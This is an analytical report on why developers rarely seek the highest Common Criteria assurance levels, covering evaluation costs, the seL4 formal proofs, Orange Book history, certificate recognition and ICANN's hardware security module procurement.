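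This problem differs from the one Akerlof describes. In Akerlof's market, sellers have too little reason to offer quality because buyers can't see it, and an informative certificate can fix that. Here, buyers would have no financial reason to pay for the hospital's safety even if they could see quality perfectly.

According to work that Dranove and Jin review, mandatory disclosure makes society worse off when cost is the only reason sellers stay silent, because they have to spend more on disclosure than it is worth. Harm to outsiders can change that conclusion. Mandatory disclosure can also backfire by discouraging sellers from looking for problems. A drug company that has to publish every study of side effects might run fewer studies, and a developer that had to publish every flaw might commission less testing.

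External harm is a good argument for more assurance than developers choose on their own, but a weaker one for the highest level. Better engineering protects the hospital, so the certificate helps only if the evaluation improves the engineering. Going from EAL6 to EAL7 doesn't add a deeper search for weaknesses, so it may prevent little additional harm for its cost.

### What the model predicts

Lower costs alone should not lead many developers to seek the highest level. The firewall maker would switch to EAL7 only if the full cost fell from 5 million to below 0.6 million, because the extra profit from EAL7 is so small. The exceptions should be products that cost little to evaluate relative to their sales. The effort of an EAL7 evaluation depends on the size of the design, not the number of units sold, so we should expect the highest certificates on small, simple designs and on designs that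 sell in very large numbers.

The model also predicts that developers will seek a higher certificate when buyers refuse products without one, but not when buyers only say they prefer it. If a large buyer raises its required level from EAL2 to EAL4, developers should get certified at EAL4 and no higher. The number of developers at the highest level should depend on how many valuable buyers require it and how many sellers their contracts can support.

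A rule that bans sales below a certain level reduces R to zero at every lower level, so developers either meet the rule or leave the market. Suppose, in the example, that a rule requires EAL5, the evaluation costs 1.5 million and profit from buyers stays at 3.6 million. The developer complies, keeps 2.1 million and does not seek a higher level. If the rule requires EAL7, complying would lose 1.3 million, so the developer withdraws the product unless it can raise its price. Rules should therefore be most effective at levels that developers can reach at a profit, and a rule that requires the highest level may reduce the number of products on sale.

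The certificate counts fit these predictions reasonably well, with many products at EAL4 to EAL6 and almost none at EAL7. This is weak support, because other explanations would fit the same counts, such as developers being unable to meet the EAL7 requirements at any price. A better test is whether the certificate level changes when a buyer or regulator changes the requirement for an unchanged product. If many developers held certificates well above what their buyers or regulators require, that would be evidence against the model, or at least a sign that L is much larger than in the example.

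## What does a top-level evaluation cost in money and time?

The choice model used an invented cost of 5 million dollars for an EAL7 certificate. Published estimates cover EAL2 to EAL4, and there is a rule of thumb for EAL6, but no developer or laboratory seems to have published the cost of an EAL7 evaluation. The best substitute is to look at the extra work EAL7 requires and what similar work cost the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

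### From EAL4 to EAL7, step by step

A developer can describe the product in ordinary language at EAL4, but much of the description has to be mathematical at EAL7. The table, based on a summary from the seL4 project, shows what the developer has to supply. "Formal" means written in mathematics, and "semi-formal" means written in the restricted notation that starts at EAL5.

| Subject | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
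|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | No formal model | No formal model | Formal | Formal |
| Functional specification (behaviour seen from outside) | Complete | Complete, semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Complete, formal |
| Design (the parts inside) | Modular | Modular, semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Complete, formal |
| Implementation | Source code or circuit design | Source code or circuit design | Complete mapping to the design | Complete mapping to the design |

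The developer starts with a model of the security policy, a mathematical definition of what "secure" means for this product. For a data diode, a simplified policy might be that nothing on the receiving network can change what anyone on the sending network observes. The developer then writes a functional specification of everything the product does at its interfaces, and a design specification of how its internal parts produce that behaviour.

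The developer also has to prove that the design permits no behaviour that the functional specification rules out, and that the functional specification permits no behaviour that breaks the policy. If both proofs hold, a product that follows the design also complies with the policy.

The proofs cover only the design. EAL7 requires just an informal mapping from the design to the source code or circuit. Evaluators check this mapping by testing and inspection, according to Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The code can therefore still contain mistakes even if the design is provably correct.

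That is one reason EAL7 also requires comprehensive testing and a demanding search for weaknesses. The laboratory needs more time, expertise and equipment than at EAL4 because it must imitate a highly capable attacker.

A developer at EAL6 has already paid for the policy model and the deepest search for weaknesses. Reaching EAL7 still takes a lot of specialist labour to produce the formal specification, the formal design and the proofs that connect them, which may help explain why so many chip makers stop at EAL6.

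### Published costs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. For its report *Information Assurance* (2006), laboratories gave GAO sample costs and durations for evaluations at EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4. No evaluation in the sample cost more than $350,000 or took longer than 25 months.

Young's lecture notes give separate ranges for EAL2 and EAL4. The same ranges appear elsewhere as feedback from Common Criteria laboratories, so the notes are probably not an independent estimate. Jackson reports in *The Common Criteria* that a typical evaluation takes two years and costs $250,000. These figures come from a 2007 paper by Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company.

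| Level | Cost | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | Young, undated |
| EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | Young, undated |
| EAL2 to EAL4 | Up to $350,000 | Up to 25 months | GAO, 2006 |
| "Typical" evaluation | $250,000 | 2 years | Smith, 2007, in Jackson |
| EAL5 | No public figure | No public figure | |
| EAL6 | About $1,000 per line of code | No public figure | Rule of thumb quoted by Klein |
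| EAL7 | No public figure | No public figure | |

For EAL4, the top of Young's range is more than twice the highest cost in GAO's sample, perhaps because the laboratories had different products in mind. Most of these figures are about twenty years old, so a developer today should expect to pay more.

These figures also leave out much of what the developer spends. Laboratory officials told GAO that developers needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. Developers and laboratories can report very different durations for the same evaluation, because developers count from the day they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Smith found that the product itself can take twice as long to develop if the developer aims for EAL4 instead of EAL2.

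Many developers apparently did not get enough in return even at these levels. Smith studied 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005 and found that only 30% of the developers had had more than one product evaluated. Since 2002, 49% of participating developers appeared to have dropped out, even after he allowed for mergers and business failures.

Figures above EAL4 are lacking partly because, in the United States in 2006, commercial laboratories tested products only up to that level and the National Security Agency tested anything higher. In Europe, commercial laboratories carry out EAL7 evaluations, as Riscure did for the Fort Fox diode, but developers and laboratories rarely publish their contracts.

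### seL4, a kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires. The design and proof took from April 2005 to July 2009, according to Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

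The proof of the seL4 kernel is much longer than the kernel itself. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. No one on the team could keep all of it in their head. The team wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

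Klein puts the verification effort at about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into the kernel proof, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The table gives his costs per line, and the last column multiplies them by 8,700 lines of C.

| Work | Person-years | Cost per line | Cost for 8,700 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verification work, including tools | 25 | $700 | $6.1 million |
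| Kernel proof alone | 12 | Under $350 | Under $3.1 million |
| Estimate for a similar kernel, same team | 8–10 | $230 | $2.0 million |
| EAL6 evaluation, by the rule of thumb | Not stated | $1,000 | $8.7 million |

The seL4 team's accounts differ slightly, because Trustworthy Systems counts the kernel's design and coding in the 25 person-years and Klein does not. A blog post from the same group, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts design, coding and proof at under $400 per line, excluding the one-off cost of tools. That was only two to three times what a comparable kernel built without a proof had cost.

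On these figures, seL4's proof seems cheap compared with an EAL6 evaluation, especially since it goes further than EAL7 requires. EAL7 requires proof only down to the design, but the seL4 team extended theirs to the C code and later to the binary that the processor runs. The work also improved the kernel. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 during verification.

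But Klein admits that the comparison "is not entirely fair". Common Criteria evaluators examine security properties, whereas the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires. A certificate also takes work other than proof, although Klein argues that proof is the most expensive part. The rule of thumb may come from a single case, since Green Hills Software apparently spent about $1,000 per line on the EAL6+ evaluation of its INTEGRITY kernel. The seL4 researchers also had an interest in making formal proof look affordable.

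Klein assumes that EAL7 costs more than EAL6. If so, an EAL7 evaluation of an 8,700-line kernel would have cost more than 8.7 million dollars. The choice model's invented figure of 5 million dollars would pay for an EAL6 evaluation of about 5,000 lines. Neither calculation is much use for a product like Arbit's diode, which has no logical behaviour to measure in lines of code. Evaluating such a simple device could cost much less.

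### Has anyone paid to certify seL4?

The seL4 kernel has apparently never gone through an EAL7 evaluation. The security researcher Paul Karger called such an evaluation, in a real system, "the most interesting next step". The seL4 project's page on certification compares the kernel's proofs with EAL7 in detail but doesn't mention any Common Criteria certificate for it.

*Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) points out that a proof does not replace a certificate, because an independent party still has to confirm that the developer did the verification properly. Someone has to pay for that check and for the certification requirements that the proofs don't cover, such as tests and controls on the development process. Since seL4 and its proofs are freely available, a company that paid to certify the kernel would also be helping its competitors. Certifying a finished product that contains seL4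 probably makes more commercial sense.

The German company Kernkonzept did pay to certify a similar small kernel, but at EAL4+, three levels below EAL7. ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, lists the certificate under *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel CC 1.0.2* (2026), and sec-certs reproduces it. The certificate is valid until April 2031.

### Designing a small product from the start

The proof effort and the rule-of-thumb estimate both grow with the amount of code, so a developer who wants EAL7 has to keep the security-critical part small. Klein considered it infeasible to prove the full correctness of systems with millions of lines of code. But a large system can be secure if most of its code cannot break the security policy.

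Klein's example is a device that connects one terminal to two secret networks, one at a time, without letting information pass between the networks. The device needs ordinary networking functions, so it runs copies of Linux with about a million lines of code each. The designers assume that Linux may leak information by any available means, so they rely only on the seL4 kernel and a 2,000-line program called the router manager. When the user switches networks, the router manager shuts down the running copy of Linux, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy that can reach only the other network.

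By the rule of thumb, an EAL6 evaluation would cost about 2 million dollars for the router manager, on top of the cost of evaluating the kernel, and a billion dollars for a single copy of Linux. The designers had to plan the separation between the router manager and Linux before they wrote the code. They also needed a version of Linux that restarts within a second or two, or switching networks would be too slow for users. A developer whose security checks are scattered through a finished product would have to rebuild it to get the same separation.

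GAO described the same effect at lower levels. If only a few modules perform the security functions, the laboratory may be able to examine only those. Developers also raised their costs by including features in the evaluation that government buyers did not require.

Keeping the code simple enough to prove correct can make a product slower. The fastest unverified version of seL4 passed a message between programs in 188 processor cycles, and the verified version took 227, about a fifth more. Klein and colleagues also accepted long worst-case delays in responding to hardware signals, although much shorter ones seemed achievable, because the faster design would have needed many more difficult proofs.

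### What happens after a patch

A certificate covers only one version of a product, in certain configurations, so any change to the evaluated part, even a security fix, takes the product outside the certificate. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier point out in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* that a developer with a flaw to fix must either release the fix and technically lose the certification, or keep selling the flawed version with its certificate. The common "plus" for a flaw-fixing procedure does not solve this, because the laboratory examines the procedure and not the patches written later.

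When a developer releases a new version, it can have the whole product evaluated again or, under a maintenance scheme, only the changes. In the US scheme that GAO studied, a developer that chose the cheaper option of evaluating only the changes had to submit a plan for maintaining the product and a report on what it would maintain. If the developer had kept its documents up to date, even a full re-evaluation could be faster and cheaper than the first.

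Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22% of certified products were under maintenance, or about 15% excluding smart cards and chips. Among databases certified at EAL4+, they found publicly known flaws in 25% of the products under maintenance and 85% of the others. This does not prove that maintenance makes products safer, because developers who pay for it may be more careful anyway, and the flaws were not necessarily in the certified configuration.

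Buyers notice the delay. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products said the products on the official list were not the most current versions. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, a 2007 magazine article, developers said that customers often had to choose between an outdated evaluated product and a current unevaluated one.

At EAL7 a change to the product can also break the proofs. The seL4 team redesigned how the kernel chooses which program to run next, to avoid long delays. Each change was small, but together they affected almost every part of the kernel that deals with scheduling, and the new proof took nine person-months. At the rate implied by Klein's figures, that is about $180,000, more than the price of an EAL2 evaluation. The team left some other improvements unverified, at least temporarily, and noted that re-verification brings diminishing returns.

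EAL7 therefore suits products that can stay the same for years, such as a data diode with no settings or software updates. Firewalls and operating systems have to change more often.

The certificate expires after five years, so the developer has to return to the certification body even if the product never changes. Some developers return much sooner. Kernkonzept's L4Re kernel had a certificate numbered 2025, also recorded by sec-certs, and received its current one in 2026. The current certificate may have been for a new version of the kernel or for a move to the new EU scheme. No public source gives the price of renewing an EAL7 certificate.

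### Was the standard itself the problem?

In a 2008 conference talk, *High-Assurance Development and Evaluation*, DeLong and Rushby of SRI International blamed the design of Common Criteria for much of the cost. EAL6 and EAL7 evaluations were already rare. Of the 186 US-validated products that Route Fifty listed in 2007, two were at EAL7 and none at EAL6.

DeLong and Rushby's main complaint is that the standard prescribes the evidence but doesn't spell out how that evidence shows a product is secure. A developer at a higher level has to produce more documents in a stricter notation, and may not be able to tell what each one contributes to security. This makes it hard to propose cheaper evidence for the same purpose. DeLong and Rushby saw little evidence that a formal specification adds much assurance unless somebody also analyses it formally. They also pointed out that some fully automated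 formal analyses had become cheaper than the semi-formal work the standard required.

They also describe an "abstraction gap", in which the requirements on the product become much stricter at the higher levels but the requirements on protection profiles do not. The developer of an EAL7 product may therefore have to translate a profile written in ordinary language into mathematics on their own. Another developer using the same profile has to repeat the work.

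Their third complaint is that the standard was poorly suited to reusing earlier evaluations, even though developers assemble systems from components, sell families of similar products and often release new versions.

DeLong and Rushby proposed a new level, which they called "EAL X" for the talk. The developer would present an explicit assurance case, which sets out the security claims, the evidence, and the argument connecting them. Evaluators could combine results for separate components instead of examining each system from scratch. At the higher levels, protection profiles would include a formal policy model that developers could build on and software tools could process. One profile could also cover a family of products and several EALs.

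The proposal would probably have removed some wasted effort, but the talk included no cost data, so how much is unknown. The 2026 edition of the standard has no EAL X.

The design of the standard also explains at best part of why developers rarely seek the highest level. Use of EAL6 later grew quickly under the same seven levels, as chip makers found ways to meet most of the high-level requirements once their markets demanded it.

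### What cheaper proofs would change

AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could reduce the labour that distinguishes EAL7 from lower levels. The task suits AI because nobody has to trust the proof's author. A checker like Isabelle accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of basic rules, whoever wrote it. According to Klein, certifiers then only need to examine the specification at the top, the properties it is meant to guarantee, and the model of the programming language at the bottom.

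If writing proofs had taken no human effort, seL4 would have saved up to twelve person-years. The savings could matter even more after the first certificate. If an AI system could repair a broken proof overnight, the nine person-months for the new scheduler would shrink to a minor effort, and developers could patch a formally verified product more often. Easier proof-writing might also make it practical to extend the proof from the design to the code, replacing some of the manual inspection.

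Other costs would remain:

- People still have to decide what the product should guarantee. A perfect proof of the wrong policy is useless to the buyer.
- The proof depends on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were all correct.
- The laboratory still has to test the product and try to break into it, and the developer still has to control its development site.
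- A certification body has to review the results. In fiscal year 2005 the US scheme lost about ten of its reviewers, and a new one needed 12 to 24 months of training.

Even if the proofs were free, an EAL7 evaluation should cost at least as much as an EAL4 evaluation, because it includes nearly everything that EAL4 requires, in a stricter form. The laboratories' old figures put an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000, and EAL7 would add a deeper search for weaknesses. Neither figure includes the developer's own time. The firewall maker in the choice model would switch to EAL7 only if the full cost fell below $600,000. Free proofs might just bring the cost below that for a very simple product, but probably not for a firewall.

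Cheaper proofs could also lead buyers to ask for proofs about larger systems. In an abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, keynote speaker Anjana Rajan warns that a system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven. Someone would first have to specify what the whole system should do, and for a large product that may be harder than writing the proof.

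## Why do large buyers stop short of the highest level?

In the choice model, a single large buyer that accepts only the highest level can lead a developer to seek it. Governments are the obvious candidates, because they hold secrets that capable attackers want. The US government tried to create a market for highly assured computers in the 1980s, but within a few years it settled for a much lower level.

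### The Orange Book

The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command moved cargo and passengers, mostly on unclassified flights, but it occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one mainframe that staff without security clearance could also use. A computer that can do this safely is called multilevel secure. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the request and what followed. Steven Lipner took part in much of this history, first as a researcher and later as a manager at a computer company. In the early 1970s, a panel of experts estimated that the lack of such computers was costing about $100 million a year.

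For most of that decade, military agencies paid contractors to develop multilevel systems. Then the Department of Defense switched to evaluating products that computer companies sold to everyone. The companies disliked this less than building to government specifications, but it made the government one customer among many.

The criteria were published in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. A centre within the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, ran the evaluations. The lowest class, D, was for systems that had failed to meet the requirements of any higher class, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The table lists the other classes and totals Lipner's yearly counts.

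| Class | Name | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Audit records, and clearing of old data before storage is reused | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels such as "secret", with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
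| B3 | Security domains | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | Formal evidence, produced with approved software, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

A1 resembles EAL7 in that developers had to prove properties of the design but not of the code. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code. The final version mentioned such proof only as a future possibility.

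The NSA's centre expected companies to have their existing products evaluated at C2, add labels to reach B1, then move on to B2 and above, where it thought the real work was. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". But 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below. Some of the 76 were for new versions of the same product.

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor became the first system to reach A1, in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When it later planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, reached A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

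### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the NSA's centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 did not provide what the Air Force had asked for, because it has no labels and so is unsuitable for a computer whose users have different clearances.

Evaluations became more common, but mostly after the deadline. Companies completed 30 evaluations across all classes in the nine years to 1992, and 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so government customers could hardly buy one without that rating. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective blog post, credits the slogan with some of the security in Windows NT, on which today's Windows is based. But in 1996, NT's C2 rating applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

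After the shift to C2, no company started a new product aimed at B2 or above. The policy may have discouraged companies, but demand was already weak. Lipner also thinks that the centre changed its emphasis partly because its leaders had accepted that multilevel security had serious practical limits.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation built a system to meet A1 and then decided not to sell it. The system, called the VAX security kernel, ran on Digital's popular VAX computers. It was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones, so that each can handle data with a different classification.

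Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year was favourable. The team had a research prototype running by 1984, but full tests at outside sites began only in late 1989. The developers considered the tests highly successful and were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

The kernel was large for a product that needed formal proof. It had almost 50,000 executable statements, whereas seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. The formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but the team never finished it, and the proof work was never as closely integrated with the programming as the developers wanted. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes lessons from the project on keeping such a system small.

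Lipner managed the group responsible and made the decision to cancel. He gave the lack of a sufficient market as the reason, and thought that cancelling was better for Digital than living with an unprofitable product. Several things had made the kernel harder to sell:

- The VAX model it ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive next to newer ones.
- To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office. Potential users complained.
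- The kernel was designed for many people sharing one machine, but customers were moving to individual workstations.
- US export controls on operating systems at B3 and A1 would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

Digital had plans to deal with these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the extra development. By then the company had worked on the kernel for most of a decade. It could not recover what it had spent on that work, so the decision depended on the cost of finishing and supporting the product, which sales at A1 apparently would not have covered.

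Some of the developers disagreed and thought there were enough potential users. Lipner was also explaining his own decision, so his account is not neutral. But other companies behaved similarly. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to market it.

### Why agencies did not insist

US agencies said they needed highly secure systems, and their requests for proposals often implied strict security requirements. They then waived or weakened those requirements, which gave developers no reason to aim for a higher level.

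An A1 product took years to build and years more to evaluate, so it was expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale. Agencies were tempted to buy a cheaper, newer and less secure product instead. Each agency that did so made the market smaller and the next A1 unit more expensive. If, hypothetically, a product cost 30 million dollars to develop and evaluate, 300 buyers could cover the cost at 100,000 dollars each, but 30 buyers would have to pay a million each.

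Multilevel security was also awkward to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tested a military message system built on the standard mathematical model of secrecy and found it almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the model that the security proofs relied on.

Commercial customers did not make up for the missing government demand. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their data than about leaks, and they had no military-style system of clearances. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* says that multilevel security stayed out of commercial products because it was expensive to develop and had few users.

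The Orange Book made the top class harder to reach by tying assurance to features. A product could get the deepest examination only if it also had labels, mandatory access rules and the other features of the lower classes. This made A1 systems large and therefore hard to prove correct. European governments preferred to separate features from assurance, and Common Criteria largely follows their approach. A data diode with only one security claim can therefore reach EAL7, though it probably could not have earned A1 under the Orange Book.

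That change removed one obstacle but did not make the highest level popular. A1 accounted for about 5% of Orange Book evaluations, and EAL7 accounts for 0.3% of current Common Criteria certificates. The two markets are very different, but these figures suggest that the tie to features was not the main problem.

### What a certificate is worth abroad

Orange Book evaluations were open only to US vendors, and other countries set up their own schemes in response. A vendor who wanted to sell in both the US and Europe often had to pay for two evaluations. Common Criteria replaced these schemes with a single standard, and governments agreed to recognise each other's certificates up to a certain level.

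The current limit dates from 8 September 2014. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* says the arrangement covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes for one type of product. For other certificates, it covers only requirements up to EAL2 and the procedure for fixing flaws. A certificate at EAL3 or above without such a profile therefore counts as EAL2 abroad. Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* explains that the limit was EAL4 under the previous arrangement, from 2000. Certificates issued before the change kept their recognition.

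A foreign agency can still read an EAL7 product's certification report and give it extra weight, but the arrangement doesn't oblige it to. If a Canadian agency requires EAL2, a Dutch diode at EAL7 and a rival's diode at EAL2 both qualify. In the choice model, R therefore often stays flat above EAL2 for sales to foreign governments.

The recognition limit cannot be the main reason EAL7 is rare. EAL7 was already far above the limit before 2014, and certificates at that level were rare then too. Since 2014, EAL2 has become less common among new certificates, while EAL6 has become more common, largely because European rules require high levels for chips and smart cards. Domestic rules seem to matter more to developers than whether other countries recognize their certificates.

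The governments said in the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* that they aimed to raise the general security of ordinary commercial products "without severely impacting price and timely availability". They wanted evaluations to give comparable and reproducible results at a reasonable cost, and recognition to extend only to the level that the collaborative profiles could achieve in common.

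The limit is probably low in large part because deep searches for weaknesses are harder to reproduce. Two laboratories that run the same list of tests should get the same result, but a deep search depends more on the skill of the people doing it. A government therefore has less reason to rely on a search that it did not supervise.

### Why the United States gave up EALs

The US scheme went further and stopped using the EAL scale for its own certificates. Lipner traces the change to the late 1990s, when more and more independent researchers began to demonstrate flaws in commercial products. Evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning whether the evaluations worked, and they eventually concluded that examining products in detail from design documents brought no benefit.

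The way companies produced those documents may help explain this. In the Orange Book years, evaluators began to insist on design documentation even for C2 and B1 products, although the criteria required very little at those classes. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write it. Their own developers did not work from it, so it had little effect on how they built the product.

The United States therefore moved to protection profiles and the tests they prescribe. In 2014 the US scheme declared that the broad evaluation of operating systems, the core of the Orange Book programme, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on, it would test only specific features of an operating system.

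A developer who wants to offer US agencies a deeper examination therefore cannot apply for a higher level at home. It can get an EAL6 or EAL7 certificate in Europe, but under the recognition arrangement that certificate counts in the United States only up to EAL2.

The evidence behind the US decision is weaker for the highest levels. Nearly all the evaluated products that researchers could attack were at low or middle levels, because so few products had been evaluated at higher ones. Those products' flaws are a good reason to doubt low- and middle-level evaluations, but they are little evidence about A1 or EAL7.

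### Commercial parts in combination

Buyers can also avoid the highest level by combining several ordinary products so that a flaw in one does not expose everything. An early example is NetTop, which NSA researchers designed under a one-year deadline. *NetTop 8 Years Later* describes it as a "technology cocktail". It combined virtual machine software from VMware, then a start-up, with Security-Enhanced Linux, a prototype operating system from the NSA that was gaining users among open-source developers. The researchers aimed to let people keep the commercial hardware and software they wanted, and to add security controls that would not get in their way.

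Digital had also used virtual machines to separate data, but it tried to build a monitor that could pass an A1 evaluation on its own. The NSA researchers instead added protection around a monitor that a company already sold for other purposes.

An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of layers. Suppose an attacker must break two products and has a 10% chance of breaking each. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds only 1% of the time. To match that, a single highly assured product would have to be a tenth as likely to be broken as either of the ordinary ones.

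But the chances are rarely independent. If both products use the same encryption library, a flaw in the library may defeat both, and the attacker's chance could be close to 10% again. A buyer who relies on layers therefore has to check that the products really are different. Somebody also has to examine how they fit together, because each certificate covers only its own product.

The commercial advantages are more certain. Other customers share each product's development cost, and the buyer can replace one layer without redesigning the other. This approach reduces demand for a single product at the highest level, even among buyers with valuable secrets.

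### A committed buyer runs out of suppliers

The agencies that wanted A1 rarely insisted on it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, did insist on the highest level for one very important device, but eventually had to accept a lower level.

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain that begins with the key signing key of the root zone, the top of the system. ICANN's IANA department keeps this key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing the key.

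The signed root went into use in July 2010. Slides published by MyNOG (2012), a network operators' group, list ICANN's requirements for the modules, including ten years of product support and FIPS 140-2 Level 4, the highest level. In 2015, ICANN replaced the modules with the Keyper Plus, a newer model from the same supplier. ICANN's *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* notes that Level 4 was a condition of the contract under which ICANN ran the IANA functions. Level 4 was therefore strictly required, and a developer met it.

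In April 2023 IANA learned that the manufacturer would stop making the Keyper, with no successor, because it was leaving that line of business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that IANA had chosen the Keyper partly because it was the only viable device at Level 4. IANA also could not move a key from a Keyper to another maker's module, which was awkward because it was about to generate the next root key, for use from roughly 2025 to 2029.

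IANA went ahead and generated the key on the old devices. It also bought more Keypers as replacements and spares, according to IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone*. Meanwhile, IANA and Verisign, the company that helps it manage the root zone, looked for a new manufacturer.

ICANN's plan (2024) named Thales's Luna USB HSM 7 module as the preferred replacement. Because the old key could not move, ICANN needed a new key on the new device and a worldwide switch to that key, planned for October 2026. Verisign holds the other root key, which signs the zone's contents every day. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign planned to start using a Thales module on 1 July 2025.

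IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* now accepts either a module validated at Level 4 under the old FIPS 140-2, even if its certificate has moved to the historical list, or a module at Level 3 under the newer FIPS 140-3, even if it is still under review. A new supplier therefore needs to reach only the second-highest level, and IANA can start using its product before the validation is complete.

The loss of protection may be small. Level 4 mainly adds physical protection to the module, and an intruder would first have to get into one of the dedicated facilities where IANA keeps the modules and everything needed to activate them.

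The episode also shows that choosing the highest level can leave a buyer dependent on a single supplier. According to a message on ICANN's mailing list, the size of Thales in the market was a major factor in the choice. A large supplier with many customers is less likely to abandon the product. Once only one maker remains at the highest level, a buyer who needs support for ten years or more may reasonably prefer a lower level with several makers.

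### The case for moderate checks

Large buyers can defend requiring a lower level by arguing that moderate checks on many current products protect more than deep checks on a few old ones. Suppose a government can spend 10 million dollars on evaluations. At the invented costs in the choice model, this pays for two evaluations at EAL7 or twenty at EAL4. The two deep evaluations are the better choice only if each prevents at least ten times as much harm as a moderate one. Delay further weakens the case for EAL7, because an agency that waits years for an evaluated version may miss improvements and security fixes.

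This argument depends on moderate checks doing some good. If evaluated products fare no better under attack than others, evaluating twenty products at a moderate level is no more useful than evaluating one. The US scheme responded by replacing general examinations with tests designed for each type of product. These tests are faster and more consistent, but a product can pass all of them and still have a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

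The argument also assumes that the possible harm is spread over many products, as it is for most government purchases, such as office computers and network switches. But if a device separates a secret network from an open one, a single failure could expose everything on the secret network, so a deep evaluation of that device could easily be worth ten moderate ones.

A government could in principle require a low level for ordinary products and the highest level for these exceptions. But there may be too few exceptions to support more than one or two developers, so a buyer who insists on the highest level could end up in ICANN's position. Lipner, discussing the Orange Book, judges that even the US government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

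## Where do rules make products reach high levels?

ICANN was a single buyer, and it lost its only supplier at the highest level. Makers of chips for passports, identity cards and electronic signatures are in a stronger position because laws and public tenders across Europe give them many customers with similar requirements. These makers hold most of the certificates at EAL5 and EAL6.

### What the rules require

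The clearest European examples combine a moderate EAL with step 5, the deepest vulnerability analysis, which is otherwise included only in EAL6 and EAL7.

The EU's digital identity wallet, an app for storing official identity documents, needs secure hardware for its cryptographic keys. An explanatory passage in the wallet rules, available from the legal database Lexaris, calls for an EAL4 evaluation of that hardware, plus vulnerability analysis comparable to step 5. The certificate would be labelled EAL4+, but the laboratory would search for weaknesses as hard as it would at EAL7. The developer wouldn't need the semi-formal and formal descriptions that make the higher levels expensive.

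The certification rules for electronic signatures are spread across several regulations. The EU's eIDAS regulation (No 910/2014) gives a "qualified" electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one if the signer uses a certified device. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EUCC scheme, names eIDAS as one of three legal texts that can require a particular protection profile. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), lists the profiles, including two for devices that a company operates remotely for signers. Both are certified at step 4 or 5 of vulnerability analysis.

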